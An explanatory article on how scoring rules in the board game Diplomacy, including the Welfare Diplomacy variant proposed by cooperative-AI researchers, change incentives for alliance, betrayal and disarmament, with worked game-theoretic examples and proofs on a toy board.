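# How scoring rules shape alliance and betrayal in multi-player strategy games

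## Diplomacy and the difference between zero-sum and general-sum games

Diplomacy is a board game of negotiation and conquest that Allan B. Calhamer released in 1959. Seven players represent the European powers on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. They bargain in private, form alliances (agreements to help, or at least not attack, one another) and move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. Chance plays no role after the players draw lots for their countries. To make progress, a player must persuade some of the other six to help. Because only one player can win, each must eventually turn on their allies or settle for less than a win.

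A scoring rule defines what counts as doing well in a game. In ordinary Diplomacy, which researchers call Standard Diplomacy to distinguish it from its variants, the winner gets everything. If the scoring changes so that all players can do well at once, do they keep their alliances and stop betraying one another? How much of any change comes from the rule, and how much from the players' dispositions?

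### How Standard Diplomacy works

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Each supply centre supports one military unit and counts towards victory. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve neutral.

A game year has a spring turn, a fall turn and a winter adjustment. Players negotiate before each spring and fall turn. The sixth edition of the rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), allows them half an hour before the opening turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. They may say anything to anyone, and neither a spoken promise nor a signed treaty binds them. Players call this talk "press", and some play a version without it. After negotiating, players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a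 fleet at sea can also carry an army across water.

After the fall turn, a power gains every supply centre that its units occupy. It keeps a centre after its unit leaves, until another power's unit occupies that centre at the end of a later fall turn. In winter, a power with more units than centres must remove the surplus, and a power with more centres than units may build units in its vacant home centres. It may also decline to build, though in Standard Diplomacy this earns no points. The first power to control 18 centres wins. Even a power that took all twelve neutral centres would hold only 15, or 16 in Russia's case, so nobody can win without taking centres from other players.

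### Why a player needs allies, and why the alliance ends

All units have the same strength, and a province holds only one, so a unit that attacks another without help cannot dislodge it. In an example from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), England has an army in Belgium, Germany has one in Ruhr, and France has one in Burgundy, which borders both. If England attacks Ruhr alone, the two armies are equally strong and neither moves. If the French army supports the attack, it gives up its own move, and the English army attacks with strength two. The German army then has to retreat or disband.

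England would need a second army to supply both units itself, but it starts the game with one army and two fleets, and a fleet cannot support an attack on an inland province such as Ruhr. If Germany keeps another army in Munich, it can defend Ruhr in two ways. That army can support Ruhr, which makes the fight two against two, or it can attack Burgundy, which cancels the French support even if the attack fails. The allies then need a third unit, which may have to come from a third ally.

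If the attack works, the English army in Ruhr and the French army in Burgundy will both be next to Munich, a German supply centre. Either can take the city with the other's support, but only one can own it. The same problem arises across the whole board. Two allies who eliminated everyone else and split the supply centres evenly would hold 17 each, one short of a win, and could get the eighteenth only from each other. According to the rulebook, a player who means to win "must eventually stand alone". Since orders are secret and simultaneous, a player learns of an ally's attack when the players read out the orders.

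In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took programs that already played Diplomacy without communicating and let some of them make binding agreements about their next moves. Those programs won up to 2.49 times as often as the same programs without that ability. Niculae and colleagues studied how alliances end in 249 online games between people, inferring friendship and hostility from players' orders. A friendship was about five times as likely to turn hostile as a hostile pair was to become friendly. Older friendships were somewhat more stable, with a 35% chance of ending at two seasons and a 23% chance at ten or more.

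The draw is the exception. Under the simpler ending rule in Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), players can agree to stop before anyone has won, and all who still have pieces on the board share the result equally. (The 2023 edition adds games with a turn or time limit, which the player with the most centres wins.) *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports on some 156,000 games between people, of which 60.1% ended in a draw and 39.9% in a solo win. Each power rarely wins alone, from 3.6% of games for Italy to 7.2% for Turkey, partly because the other players often unite against a leader.

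A coalition that plays for a draw can therefore stay together to the end. But if survivors share the points equally, each gets a third in a three-way draw and half in a two-way draw, so two of three partners still have a reason to eliminate the third. Some tournaments instead divide the points of a draw by supply centres, which gives each partner a reason to take centres from the others.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and welfare

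In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how well a player has done. The table below gives the payoffs under two scoring rules for an invented game in which three players, A, B and C, each choose to farm or to raid. Under one rule, the players divide a fixed prize of 12 coins. Under the other, each player keeps whatever it has grown or seized. The players are interchangeable, so the row in which A raids alone also applies when B or C raids alone.

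| Choices | Fixed prize: A, B, C | Sum | Own harvest: A, B, C | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three farm | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 125 |
| A raids; B and C farm | 2, 5, 5 | 12 | 2, 4, 4 | 10 | 32 |
| A and B raid; C farms | 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 8, 8, 1 | 17 | 64 |
| All three raid | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 8 |

A game with a fixed prize is *zero-sum* (strictly, constant-sum) because the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is a loss to others. Subtracting an equal share of that total from each player's payoff makes the payoffs add up to zero, hence the name. Standard Diplomacy is zero-sum as long as a win and a draw award the same total. Paquette and colleagues, for instance, trained a program with a scoring rule that gave a solo winner 34 points and divided the same 34 points among the players in a draw.

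Players can cooperate under zero-sum scoring when there are more than two of them. For example, A and B can each gain two coins by ganging up on C. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that adding a third player typically gives some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the remaining player. However, all three players cannot gain from cooperating, because the prize is fixed.

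The harvest columns show a *general-sum* game, in which the total depends on what the players do. Here the total ranges from 6 to 17, so all three can gain or lose together.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. With harvest scoring, universal farming is an equilibrium, because a lone raider would drop from 5 to 2. Universal raiding is also an equilibrium, because a lone farmer would drop from 2 to 1. The raid by A and B on C is not, since C could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by raiding as well. Because the definition covers only changes by a single player, universal farming counts as an equilibrium even though A and B could each go from 5 to 8 by switching to raiding together.

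An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Universal raiding is inefficient, because all three players would do better if they all farmed. Universal farming is efficient, and so is the raid on C, since every alternative to the raid leaves A or B worse off. With the fixed prize, every outcome is efficient, because a player can gain a coin only if another player loses one.

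Efficiency alone is therefore not enough to rank peaceful farming against the raid on C. That requires a measure of *social welfare*, or how well all players do together. The simplest measure is the sum of payoffs, which is 17 for the raid and 15 for farming. *Nash welfare* multiplies the payoffs instead, which puts farming ahead, 125 to 64.

The product falls so far because C gets almost nothing. One more unit for C would double it, from 64 to 128, while one more unit for A would raise it only to 72. Either change would add one to the sum. If C got zero, the product would be zero no matter how much A and B got. The *root Nash welfare* is the n-th root of the product for n players, which puts it back on the scale of a single payoff. It is 5 when everyone farms and 4 in the raid, although the average payoff in the raid is about 5.7.

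*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) places the product of utilities between Jeremy Bentham's standard, the sum of utilities, and John Rawls's, the utility of the worst-off. The product is called Nash welfare after John Nash, who studied it in his work on bargaining. One could also compute it for the fixed prize, but there it would measure only how evenly the players had split the coins.

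### Capture, broken promise and lie

When one ally marches into the other's city, onlookers call it a betrayal. The move may involve a capture, a broken promise and a lie, each of which can occur without the others.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) counts a supply centre as stolen when an invasion transfers it from one player to another. Such a capture need not involve betrayal, because two powers that have been openly at war since the first spring can steal from each other every year without breaking a promise.

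*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) defines a broken promise formally. If player *i* promises player *j* an action *a*, and *A* is the set of orders that *i* finally submits, the promise is broken if *a* is not in *A*. Kramár and colleagues use much the same idea for agreements between programs, where each side accepts a restricted set of actions and violates the agreement by taking any action outside that set.

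Suppose Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden. Germany breaks its promise if it attacks the English in Norway instead, but also if it goes to Denmark to hold off France and doesn't tell England, even though it may have meant to keep its word. Wongkamjan and colleagues count even the second case as deception, because England is left with a false belief and may waste a support order as a result. This is a sensible way to measure the harm to England but a poor way to judge Germany's character, because it treats a change of plan the same as a planned betrayal.

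Whether a message is a lie depends on what the sender believes when sending it. Nobody else can see that, so Wongkamjan and colleagues asked human players to mark their own messages as truthful or deceptive. A lie does not have to capture a centre. In an example printed by Renegade Game Studios, Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. The German army in Berlin therefore cannot move to Prussia, the German fleet in Kiel cannot move to Berlin, and no centre changes hands. Players can also lie without promising anything, for example about what a third player intends, and some of the best players deceive without ever saying anything untrue.

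Studies define betrayal differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. Niculae and colleagues define it by players' actions alone, so a player can betray a partner without ever having promised them anything. They require an established friendship, with at least two consecutive and reciprocated acts of support over at least three seasons, followed by at least two hostile acts. The betrayer is whoever commits the first hostile act.

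### Where the idea of a different scoring rule came from

The proposal to change Diplomacy's scoring came from cooperative AI, a field that studies how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. Its founders thought that research had focused on the wrong games. The celebrated results were in chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, a rough method, and compared their citations of multi-agent work. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10–15% of these citations were to studies of purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

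There were decent reasons to prefer two-player zero-sum games. They are mathematically tractable, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that they are exciting to watch and easy to score, since the program either beat its opponent or didn't. The obvious alternative was a game in which all players share one goal, such as the card game Hanabi. These players have to coordinate, but they have no motive to cheat one another, so problems of trust and commitment hardly arise.

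Mukobi and colleagues found that most existing multi-agent tests were either zero-sum or purely cooperative. One exception they named was Melting Pot, a collection of small grid worlds where players' interests partly conflict, but they saw little room in it for talk or long-range planning. Standard Diplomacy has plenty of both, but they considered its scoring a drawback. Every outcome is Pareto-efficient, so the seven players have nothing to gain as a group, and a skilled player can be expected to put much of their effort into deceiving and obstructing the others. In October 2023 they proposed Welfare Diplomacy, which keeps the map, orders and private messages but has no winner. Players instead earn points for supply centres they do not use to support units.

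## What each scoring rule rewards

Under Diplomacy's rulebooks, a player who reaches 18 centres wins, but players have had to invent scoring rules for the many games that stop before anyone does. Brandon Fogel, writing in the spring 2020 issue of the hobby magazine *Diplomacy World*, argues that these rules are part of the game's definition, because two players are not really playing the same game if only one of them values finishing with the most centres. David Maletsky disagrees in the fall 2020 issue, arguing that the object is a solo win and that scoring exists only to break ties. His view leaves open what a player who cannot reach 18 centres should aim for.

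Suppose four players survive. A and B hold 10 supply centres each, C holds 8 and D holds 6. If A takes one centre from its ally B, how much A gains depends on the scoring rule.

### Rules that divide a fixed prize

Under *winner takes all*, a player scores 1 for reaching 18 centres and 0 otherwise. All four players score 0 whether or not A attacks. The eleventh centre is useful to A only as a step towards the eighteenth, and D, who has little hope of winning, scores 0 whichever other player wins. The game is not constant-sum, since the payoffs add up to 0 if nobody wins and 1 if somebody does. The players can make little use of this, because they could all gain only by drawing lots for the winner and then helping that player to 18 centres.

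*Draw-size scoring* also gives a solo winner the whole prize, but if nobody wins, the survivors share it equally:

score of each survivor = 1 / number of survivors

A gets 25% both before and after the attack, so capturing the centre does not raise its score by itself. Eliminating D, however, would raise the other three from 25% to 33.3% each. According to Fogel, players under this rule try to find a good ally quickly and keep that ally all game. Luiz Neto points out in the fall issue of *Diplomacy World* that the rule often hurts the small powers it seems to protect, because the large ones eliminate them to avoid sharing the draw.

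If the players instead divided the prize in proportion to their centres, a method that Paquette and colleagues describe, the attack would raise A's share from 10/34 to 11/34, or from 29.4% to 32.4%. *Sum-of-squares scoring* goes further. If *Cᵢ* is the number of centres that player *i* holds at the end, and nobody has reached 18, then

score of player *i* = *Cᵢ*² / (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²)

In the example, the squares are 100, 100, 64 and 36, which add up to 300, so A has 33.3%. After the attack they are 121, 81, 64 and 36, which add up to 302, so A has about 40.1% and B drops to 26.8%. C and D, who did nothing, also lose a little because the sum of squares has grown.

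Squaring favours large powers. A starts with 1.7 times as many centres as D but 2.8 times the score, and a centre taken from B is worth 6.7 percentage points to A but only 4.7 to D. Fogel observes that sum-of-squares scoring gives players a significant incentive to break an alliance mid-game and go for a large centre count, while a power with three centres or fewer has little left to play for. By 2020 sum-of-squares had replaced draw-size scoring as the most popular rule in the North American hobby, because many players found its games more exciting.

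So two rules can divide the same prize on the same map and still treat an alliance differently. Players also respond to rules in ways their designers do not foresee. In 2019 Fogel and three other Chicago players devised a rule called Tribute, partly to discourage unbreakable alliances. A solo winner gets 100 points. If nobody wins outright, each player gets one point per centre, the survivors share another 66 equally, and each survivor pays the leader one point for every centre the leader holds above six. Tied leaders split these payments. In the example, A and B would have 30.5 points each. If A took one centre from B, A would have 42.5 and B would have 20.5.

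Five of the seven games in the first round of Chicago's 2020 tournament ended with a shared first place, even though leading allies had much to gain by betraying each other. Fogel thinks the format contributed, since many players were content with a moderate score that would get them into the final. But shared first places also rose in a separate online league, from one in seven Tribute games before the tournament to three in six after it. Fogel thinks this happened because second place was now worth so little that an alliance could survive only if the partners tied. The samples are small, but they suggest that a rule written to break up alliances can also make them more equal.

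### Why a share of the total changes nothing

It might seem that players would stop attacking one another if each received a share of everyone's success. With a fixed prize, this has no effect. Suppose the payoffs *u*₁ to *uₙ* always add up to a constant *c*, and the rule now gives each player an extra share α of the total. Player *i* receives

*uᵢ* + α(*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*) = *uᵢ* + α*c*

The bonus α*c* is the same whatever anyone does, so if attacking scored higher than keeping the peace without the bonus, it still does with it, by the same margin. With sum-of-squares scoring and a share of one half, A would have 83.3 points in peace and 90.1 after the attack, and would still gain 6.7 points by attacking. The bonus also adds the same amount to the expected score of every gamble, because it is equal in every outcome, so the game's Nash equilibria don't change.

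Leaving out a player's own payoff and adding a share β of the other players' payoffs does not help either. Their payoffs add up to *c* − *uᵢ*, so player *i* receives

*uᵢ* + β(*c* − *uᵢ*) = (1 − β)*uᵢ* + β*c*

When β is below 1, every gain and loss shrinks by the same proportion, so the player's preferences don't change. At β = 1 the player is indifferent to the result, and above 1 it prefers to lose.

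This argument applies only to the sum. A player who cared about Nash welfare, or about whoever was doing worst, would behave differently even with a fixed prize, because those measures depend on how evenly the players divide it. But such a player could only redistribute the prize. All the players can gain at once only if the total can rise, which requires a source of points that they do not take from one another.

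A fixed total also makes the score useless as a measure of how well a group has done. Under sum-of-squares scoring, seven copies of the same program will average exactly 1/7 whether they keep the peace for ten years or fight until one of them wins. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) used this scoring to test a program that played without messages, and *DipLLM* (2025) used it to test a language model trained to play. Both compare their programs with a baseline of 1/7, or 14.3%, the average score of a player as strong as the other six. This is a sensible way to find out which of two programs is stronger.

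### Square roots of centres

One way to let the total vary is to make each additional centre worth less than the one before. Mukobi and colleagues considered such a rule before settling on Welfare Points. The game would end after a fixed number of turns, and each player would score in proportion to the square root of its centres:

score of player *i* = √*Cᵢ*

If A took a centre from B, A's score would rise by 0.154, from 3.162 to 3.317, and B's would fall by 0.162, from 3.162 to 3, so the total would fall slightly. Mukobi and colleagues suggest that a rule of this kind, if curved enough, would produce much less conflict, because the risk of losing centres would often outweigh the hope of gaining them.

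The square root curves only slightly at this size, though. Suppose A can start a fight that will either gain or lose it one centre. With ten centres, the fight is worth starting if A's chance of winning is above 51%, compared with 50% if every centre counted the same. The threshold is 54% with three centres and 71% with only one. The rule would therefore make small powers cautious but barely restrain large ones. It would also do little to protect an ally who had left a centre unguarded, since A would be nearly certain to take it. If players did keep the peace under this rule, it would probably be mainly because their units were still guarding their centres.

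### The rules of Welfare Diplomacy

Welfare Diplomacy makes three changes to the standard rules. After each winter adjustment, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its supply centres minus its units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if somebody has reached 18 centres before then. There is no winner, and each player's aim is to collect as many Welfare Points as it can. If *Cᵢₜ* and *Uᵢₜ* are the centres and units that player *i* has after the winter of year *t*, its final score is

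*Wᵢ* = Σₜ (*Cᵢₜ* − *Uᵢₜ*)

In winter a player may either build or disband any number of units, as long as it ends up with no more units than centres. Its score for a winter is therefore never negative, and it keeps the points it has already earned.

A power with ten centres and ten units scores nothing. It can gain a point each winter by capturing an eleventh centre without adding a unit, or by disbanding one unit, for as long as the change lasts. The captured centre may come from another player, but disbanding a unit takes nothing from the other players, so it provides a source of points that the fixed-prize rules lack. The players' combined score each winter is the number of centres they own minus the number of units on the board. Once they have taken all the neutral centres, further conquest only moves points between players, and only disarmament can raise the total. The maximum is 34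 points a year, when the players own every centre and have no units.

Disarmament also leaves those centres open to attack. Suppose A, B, C and D have disbanded everything and score 10, 10, 8 and 6 points each winter. In the winter before the last year, A builds one unit in a home centre, so it scores 9 instead of 10. The unit moves in spring and again in fall, and captures a centre of B's two provinces away after the fall turn. In the final winter, A disbands the unit and scores 11. Over the two winters, A breaks even and B loses a point.

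With two years left, the attack earns A a net gain of one point if nobody retaliates. A again gives up a point in the winter when it builds, then captures the centre the following year, disbands the unit, and scores 11 in each of the last two winters. A could instead keep the unit for the second year and take another centre. Its net gain would still be one point, because it would give up a second point to keep the unit before the extra centre earned one, but the other players would lose three points between them instead of two. The single capture gains another point for every additional year that A holds the centre.

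The proofs about disarmament address a separate question, whether anyone can retaliate in time, for a simplified map. According to the rules summary in *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning and social reasoning for language models, a power that has lost all its home centres cannot build again until it recaptures one. An attacker who strikes the home centres first can therefore stop the victim from rearming.

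The table compares the position before and after A's attack. For Welfare Points, it compares the scores with and without the attack. These scores cover the winter in which A builds and every later winter.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Draw-size (%) | 25 → 25 | 25 → 25 | 25 → 25 | 25 → 25 | 100 → 100 |
| Sum-of-squares (%) | 33.3 → 40.1 | 33.3 → 26.8 | 21.3 → 21.2 | 12.0 → 11.9 | 100 → 100 |
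| Tribute | 30.5 → 42.5 | 30.5 → 20.5 | 20.5 → 19.5 | 18.5 → 17.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Square root | 3.162 → 3.317 | 3.162 → 3.000 | 2.828 → 2.828 | 2.449 → 2.449 | 11.602 → 11.595 |
| Welfare Points, one year left | 20 → 20 | 20 → 19 | 16 → 16 | 12 → 12 | 68 → 67 |
| Welfare Points, two years left | 30 → 31 | 30 → 28 | 24 → 24 | 18 → 18 | 102 → 101 |

Comparing a single capture leaves out what happens afterwards, such as revenge or a better position for the next attack. Fogel concedes the same weakness in a more thorough calculation, which averages the value of the next centre over all possible divisions of the board.

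Welfare Diplomacy rewards each player only for their own score, despite its name. With two years left, A's attack raises A's score by one point but lowers the group's total by one. If each player's score were the group's total instead, attacking would lower A's score. Adding a share of the total to each player's score can therefore change incentives here, unlike in a game where the total is fixed, though how large that share must be depends on the game.

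The rule also doesn't reward players for finishing ahead of the others. In the last year, attacking B would lower B's score without raising A's, so A has a reason to attack only if it wants to beat B. If everyone played for rank, players would again be competing for a fixed set of places. Mukobi and colleagues therefore told their language-model players to maximise their own points, not to try to finish with the most. Even so, one model playing Austria generated reasoning that France was in the lead and Austria had to remain competitive.

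### The designers' three criteria

Mukobi and colleagues set three criteria for a game that would test how well AI systems cooperate. The game should let all players do better by working together in ways that are rational for each of them. Skilled play should depend mostly on abilities that help everyone, and less on betrayal or collusion against other players. The game should also include real bargaining problems, in which players want different agreements and all risk a worse outcome if they fail to agree.

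Under one formal definition, a game has room for rational cooperation if it has a Nash equilibrium that is better for some players than another equilibrium and worse for none. The farming game with harvest scoring meets this definition, but draw-size, sum-of-squares and Tribute scoring do not, because the total score is fixed. Winner takes all is no better in practice, because two players can never both succeed.

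Welfare Diplomacy lets all the players gain at once. If they all keep as many units as they have centres, they all score zero. Mukobi and colleagues programmed players to divide the neutral centres peacefully in the first year and then disband all their units. Italy ends up with four centres and the other six powers with five each, and they keep these for the rest of the game. The result shows how much players can gain by cooperating, but not that self-interested players would stick to the arrangement. The proof that such behaviour can be an equilibrium covers a much simpler board, and for the full map it remains a conjecture.

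The square-root rule probably has better and worse equilibria too. Mukobi and colleagues reject it because they also want efficient play to require considerable skill at cooperating. Under that rule, players could take the neutral centres and then leave their units in place until near the end of the game. They would have little to coordinate, and nobody would have to give up their defences. In Welfare Diplomacy, players have to agree on a disarmament schedule that never leaves anyone tempted to seize another player's centres, and be ready to punish anyone who does.

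Mukobi and colleagues suspect that keeping the peace under the square-root rule takes little skill, though they report no games played under it. That is a reasonable objection to the rule as a test, but it would be a strange one if the rule were meant to keep the peace, since people who want their allies to stop attacking them would presumably be glad if this took little skill. Welfare Diplomacy offers larger joint gains, but players can collect them only by making themselves vulnerable.

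All the fixed-prize rules do badly on the criterion of cooperative skill because they reward deception and obstruction. Mukobi and colleagues expect the best equilibria under Welfare Points to involve little deception or domination, and they think the same may be true of square roots. But this applies only if everyone plays one of those equilibria. In the worked attack, a player with two years left can still profit from betraying neighbours who are slow to respond, so skill at betrayal loses its value only when the other players are good at deterring it.

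The Balkans provide a likely example of a bargaining problem. Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey can all reach some of the neutral centres in Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece, and a centre taken in the first year of a ten-year game is worth ten Welfare Points. If Austria and Russia both send one unsupported unit to Rumania, neither gets in. If they do this every turn, nobody gets the ten points. Each would rather let the other have the centre than see it wasted, if only because the quarrel also ties up units they could disband, but each would most like to take it itself. Square-root scoring creates the same sort of problem. When players divide a fixed prize, a quarrel between two of them can leave both worse off, but the other players gain what they lose, so no outcome is worse for the seven as a group.

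Because the total varies, researchers can also use Welfare Diplomacy for experiments that would make no sense with a fixed prize, such as adding a mediator whose only goal is to raise social welfare. Mukobi and colleagues see the lack of a community of skilled human players as its main disadvantage. The strongest programs for Standard Diplomacy learned from large collections of human games, and no comparable collection exists for Welfare Diplomacy.

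### Variations and players' reactions

Mukobi and colleagues considered three further changes and asked Diplomacy players about them on several online forums. Reactions were mixed, and the researchers adopted none of the changes.

One option was to weight Welfare Points by year. If later years counted for more, the last-year attack would gain points instead of breaking even. For example, if the final winter were worth double, A would give up one point to build the unit and get two back for the captured centre. Giving early years more weight would make the attack lose points, and would also reward players for disarming sooner.

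Another possibility was to let players trade points directly, which could settle some bargaining problems. For example, Russia could take Rumania and give Austria part of the ten points it would earn there, leaving both better off than if they had blocked each other all game. The agreement would raise the total, although the trade itself would not change it. But a player with a large army could also demand points from its neighbours in exchange for leaving them alone.

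The third was to let players build more units than they had centres and lose points for the excess. A power with ten centres and twelve units would lose two points that winter. A victim with few centres left could then raise a larger army to defend itself, but an aggressor could do the same to attack. Players could also end the game with negative scores, which the existing rule prevents.

The people who replied to the forum posts generally liked Welfare Diplomacy, though none of them had played it. They expected more stable alliances and more agreements to disarm, but not a complete change of strategy, because centres are valuable under both rules. One worried that endings would be dull, because a country might reach a stalemate line, a defensive position that attackers cannot break, then disband the units it did not need and collect points for the rest of the game without caring what happened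 elsewhere. They predicted that players would build up their forces and expand at first, cooperate more in the middle of the game and disband heavily at the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it, and they still expected players to betray one another in the last years.

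## When disarmament is an equilibrium and when an attack pays

The forum players were guessing about a map with 34 supply centres and seven unequal powers. To prove results about disarmament, Mukobi and colleagues used a much smaller board, where they could check the possible attacks case by case.

### The toy board

The board has *n* players and 2*n* supply centres. Each player starts with one unit in its only home centre, which borders a single neutral centre. The neutral centres all border one another. A unit therefore needs three moves to get from A's home to B's, passing through A's neutral centre and then B's, but a year has only two moves.

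All players follow the same plan. On the first turn, each moves into the neutral centre next to its home. They all stay put until the winter of year *k*, then disband their units. If one player departs from the plan, the others retaliate by taking its centres.

A player with two centres and one unit earns one point each winter, and after disarming it earns two. In a game of *T* years, each player's total is

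(*k* − 1) + 2(*T* − *k* + 1) = 2*T* − *k* + 1

In a ten-year game, players who disarm in year 1 finish with 20 points each and players who disarm in year 10 finish with 11. Each year of delay costs everybody a point. (In the main text of their paper, Mukobi and colleagues write as if players who wait until the last winter earn nothing before then. By the formula in their own appendix, they earn a point in each of the nine earlier winters.)

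With at least six players, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every *k* from 1 to *T* except *k* = *T* − 2, which is year 8 in a ten-year game (Theorem 1). Disarming in year 1 is also Pareto-efficient, because every centre then earns a point every winter, the most any arrangement could produce.

If everyone waits until the last winter to disarm, the plan needs little enforcement. A's unit sits in its neutral centre and blocks the only route to A's home. A cannot take B's neutral centre without support, because B's unit is there. A second unit would not help, because A would have to build it at home, where it could support a move only into A's own neutral centre. The only temptation is to disarm early, which earns two points that winter instead of one. If A does this, two other players move into its undefended centres the next year, and one of them stays in A's home to stop it from rebuilding.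 Three players are enough for this part of the proof.

### The year in which an attack pays

Disarming earlier is harder to enforce, because nobody has a unit ready when somebody cheats. Suppose everyone has agreed to disband in the winter of year *k*, but A keeps its unit and builds a second one at home. A scores 0 that winter instead of 2. The others have no units and cannot build any until the following winter, so A moves unopposed for a year. Its first unit goes through B's neutral centre to B's home, and its second takes C's neutral centre. A now has four centres, so it disbands one unit and scores 3.

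The others build that winter and fight back the next year. According to the proof, A may still hold four centres at the end of that year but cannot keep them for another year. If the game ends then, A disbands its last unit and scores 4. The table shows the result of this attack in a ten-year game, depending on when the players had agreed to disarm.

| Agreed year of disarmament | A's points from that winter on, if it disarms | A's points from that winter on, if it attacks | Gain from attacking |
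|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | −1 |
| 8 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 | +1 |
| 9 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

If A attacks in year 9, it can capture two centres but has only one winter to profit from them, so it breaks even. If it attacks in year 7, the others have an extra year to take everything A owns. Only an attack in year 8 gives A enough time to use the stolen centres and the others too little time to recover them. Mukobi and colleagues also work through attacks in which A ends its first year with fewer centres or more units. A can be one point ahead after the second year of an attack, but at every other stage it is level or behind. If A keeps its old unit without building a second, it never does better than break even.

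On the toy board, players can avoid the problem by choosing any other year. The exception is more useful for showing that attacks in general profit from the gap between how fast a player can seize centres and how fast the others can rearm and retake them.

A player who disarms with everyone else can gain by rearming later if nobody retaliates. On the full map, an unanswered attack with two years left earned A a point, and the toy board gives the same result. Suppose the players disarmed in year 1. In the winter of year 8, A builds a unit and scores 1 instead of 2. In year 9, the unit takes B's neutral centre, and A disbands the unit and scores 3. If A scored 3 again in year 10, it would have 7 points from the three winters, compared with 6 for staying disarmed.

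But B still has its home centre and can build there in the winter of year 9, and C can build too. In year 10, B's unit returns to B's neutral centre and C's unit takes A's neutral centre. A is left with only its home and scores 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 points over the three winters. A could keep its unit to defend what it has, but each unit lowers its score by a point every winter, and the proof shows that A would at best break even.

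This attack is weaker than the one in the table for two reasons. A has only one home centre, so it can rebuild only one unit, and that unit cannot reach another player's home within the year. An attacker who never disarmed already has a unit in the middle of the board and can seize a home centre before its owner can build. On this board, then, the peace is most at risk in the winter when everyone is supposed to disarm, and it is fairly safe once they all have.

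### Would the others really retaliate?

A Nash equilibrium requires only that the threatened punishment would make cheating unprofitable, not that the punishers would want to carry it out. The stricter standard of *subgame perfection* requires the players' strategies to be an equilibrium from every position onwards, including positions reached only after somebody has cheated. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that their strategies may fail this test, because a punisher might earn more by doing something else.

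In the example of the player who rearms, retaliating doesn't lower B's or C's total score. B scores 0 when it builds and 2 after recovering its neutral centre, instead of the 1 and 1 it would have scored by accepting the loss. C scores 1 and then 3 instead of 2 and 2. With another year to play, both would come out ahead. But if D, E and F build as well, each of them loses a point, because the only centre left for them to take from A is its home, which they cannot reach in time.

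The punishers therefore have to agree on who will build and who will get the spoils. Larger attacks make this harder. In the proof, when the attacker has two units, the other players build every unit they can, and some of those units only block a province or cut the attacker's support. Each player would rather leave the blocking and cutting to somebody else. A player who has built a unit to punish A may also be tempted to attack D, whose centres are just as poorly defended as A's.

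This is the price of disarming early. Players who keep their units until year 10 can deal with a cheat by having two of them walk into empty provinces. Players who disarm in year 1 need several of them to rearm in the same winter and then coordinate their moves, which in some positions includes ordering two of their own units into the same province so that both bounce and the attacker's unit cannot retreat there. The reward for being able to do all this is nine extra points each. (The language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested were, for the most part, far too trusting to punish anybody.)

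The punishers must also decide when to stop. The proof for year 10 works whether they hold a cheat's home for the rest of the game or give the cheat a second chance and return to the old arrangement. Forgiveness leads to higher Nash welfare, because a cheat who is never forgiven scores nothing for the rest of the game. But the two players who hold the cheat's centres each lose points when they give them back, and everyone has to rebuild trust with someone who has just broken an agreement.

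### When two players attack together

Theorem 1 allows for only one cheat at a time. In a game built around alliances, this seems a more serious limitation than the doubts about whether punishment is credible.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, studied situations in which players can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, as in Diplomacy. Any agreement must therefore be self-enforcing. It must be a Nash equilibrium, but that is not enough, because several players may all gain by deviating together.

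Moreno and Wooders (1996) compare two standard ways to strengthen the requirement. Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium* (1959) rules out every joint departure that would benefit the players who take part. Moreno and Wooders consider this too strict, since some conspiracies would fail because the conspirators would betray one another. A *coalition-proof* equilibrium has to withstand only self-enforcing departures, meaning those where no smaller group of the conspirators could profit from a further departure that is also self-enforcing.

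Suppose the six players on the toy board have agreed to disarm in year 1 of a ten-year game, but A and B secretly agree to keep their units. In year 2, A's unit moves through F's neutral centre into F's home, and B's unit takes the neutral centre behind it. F has no centres left and cannot build. A and B now have three centres each. If they then disband their units and nobody interferes, each finishes with 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 points instead of 20.

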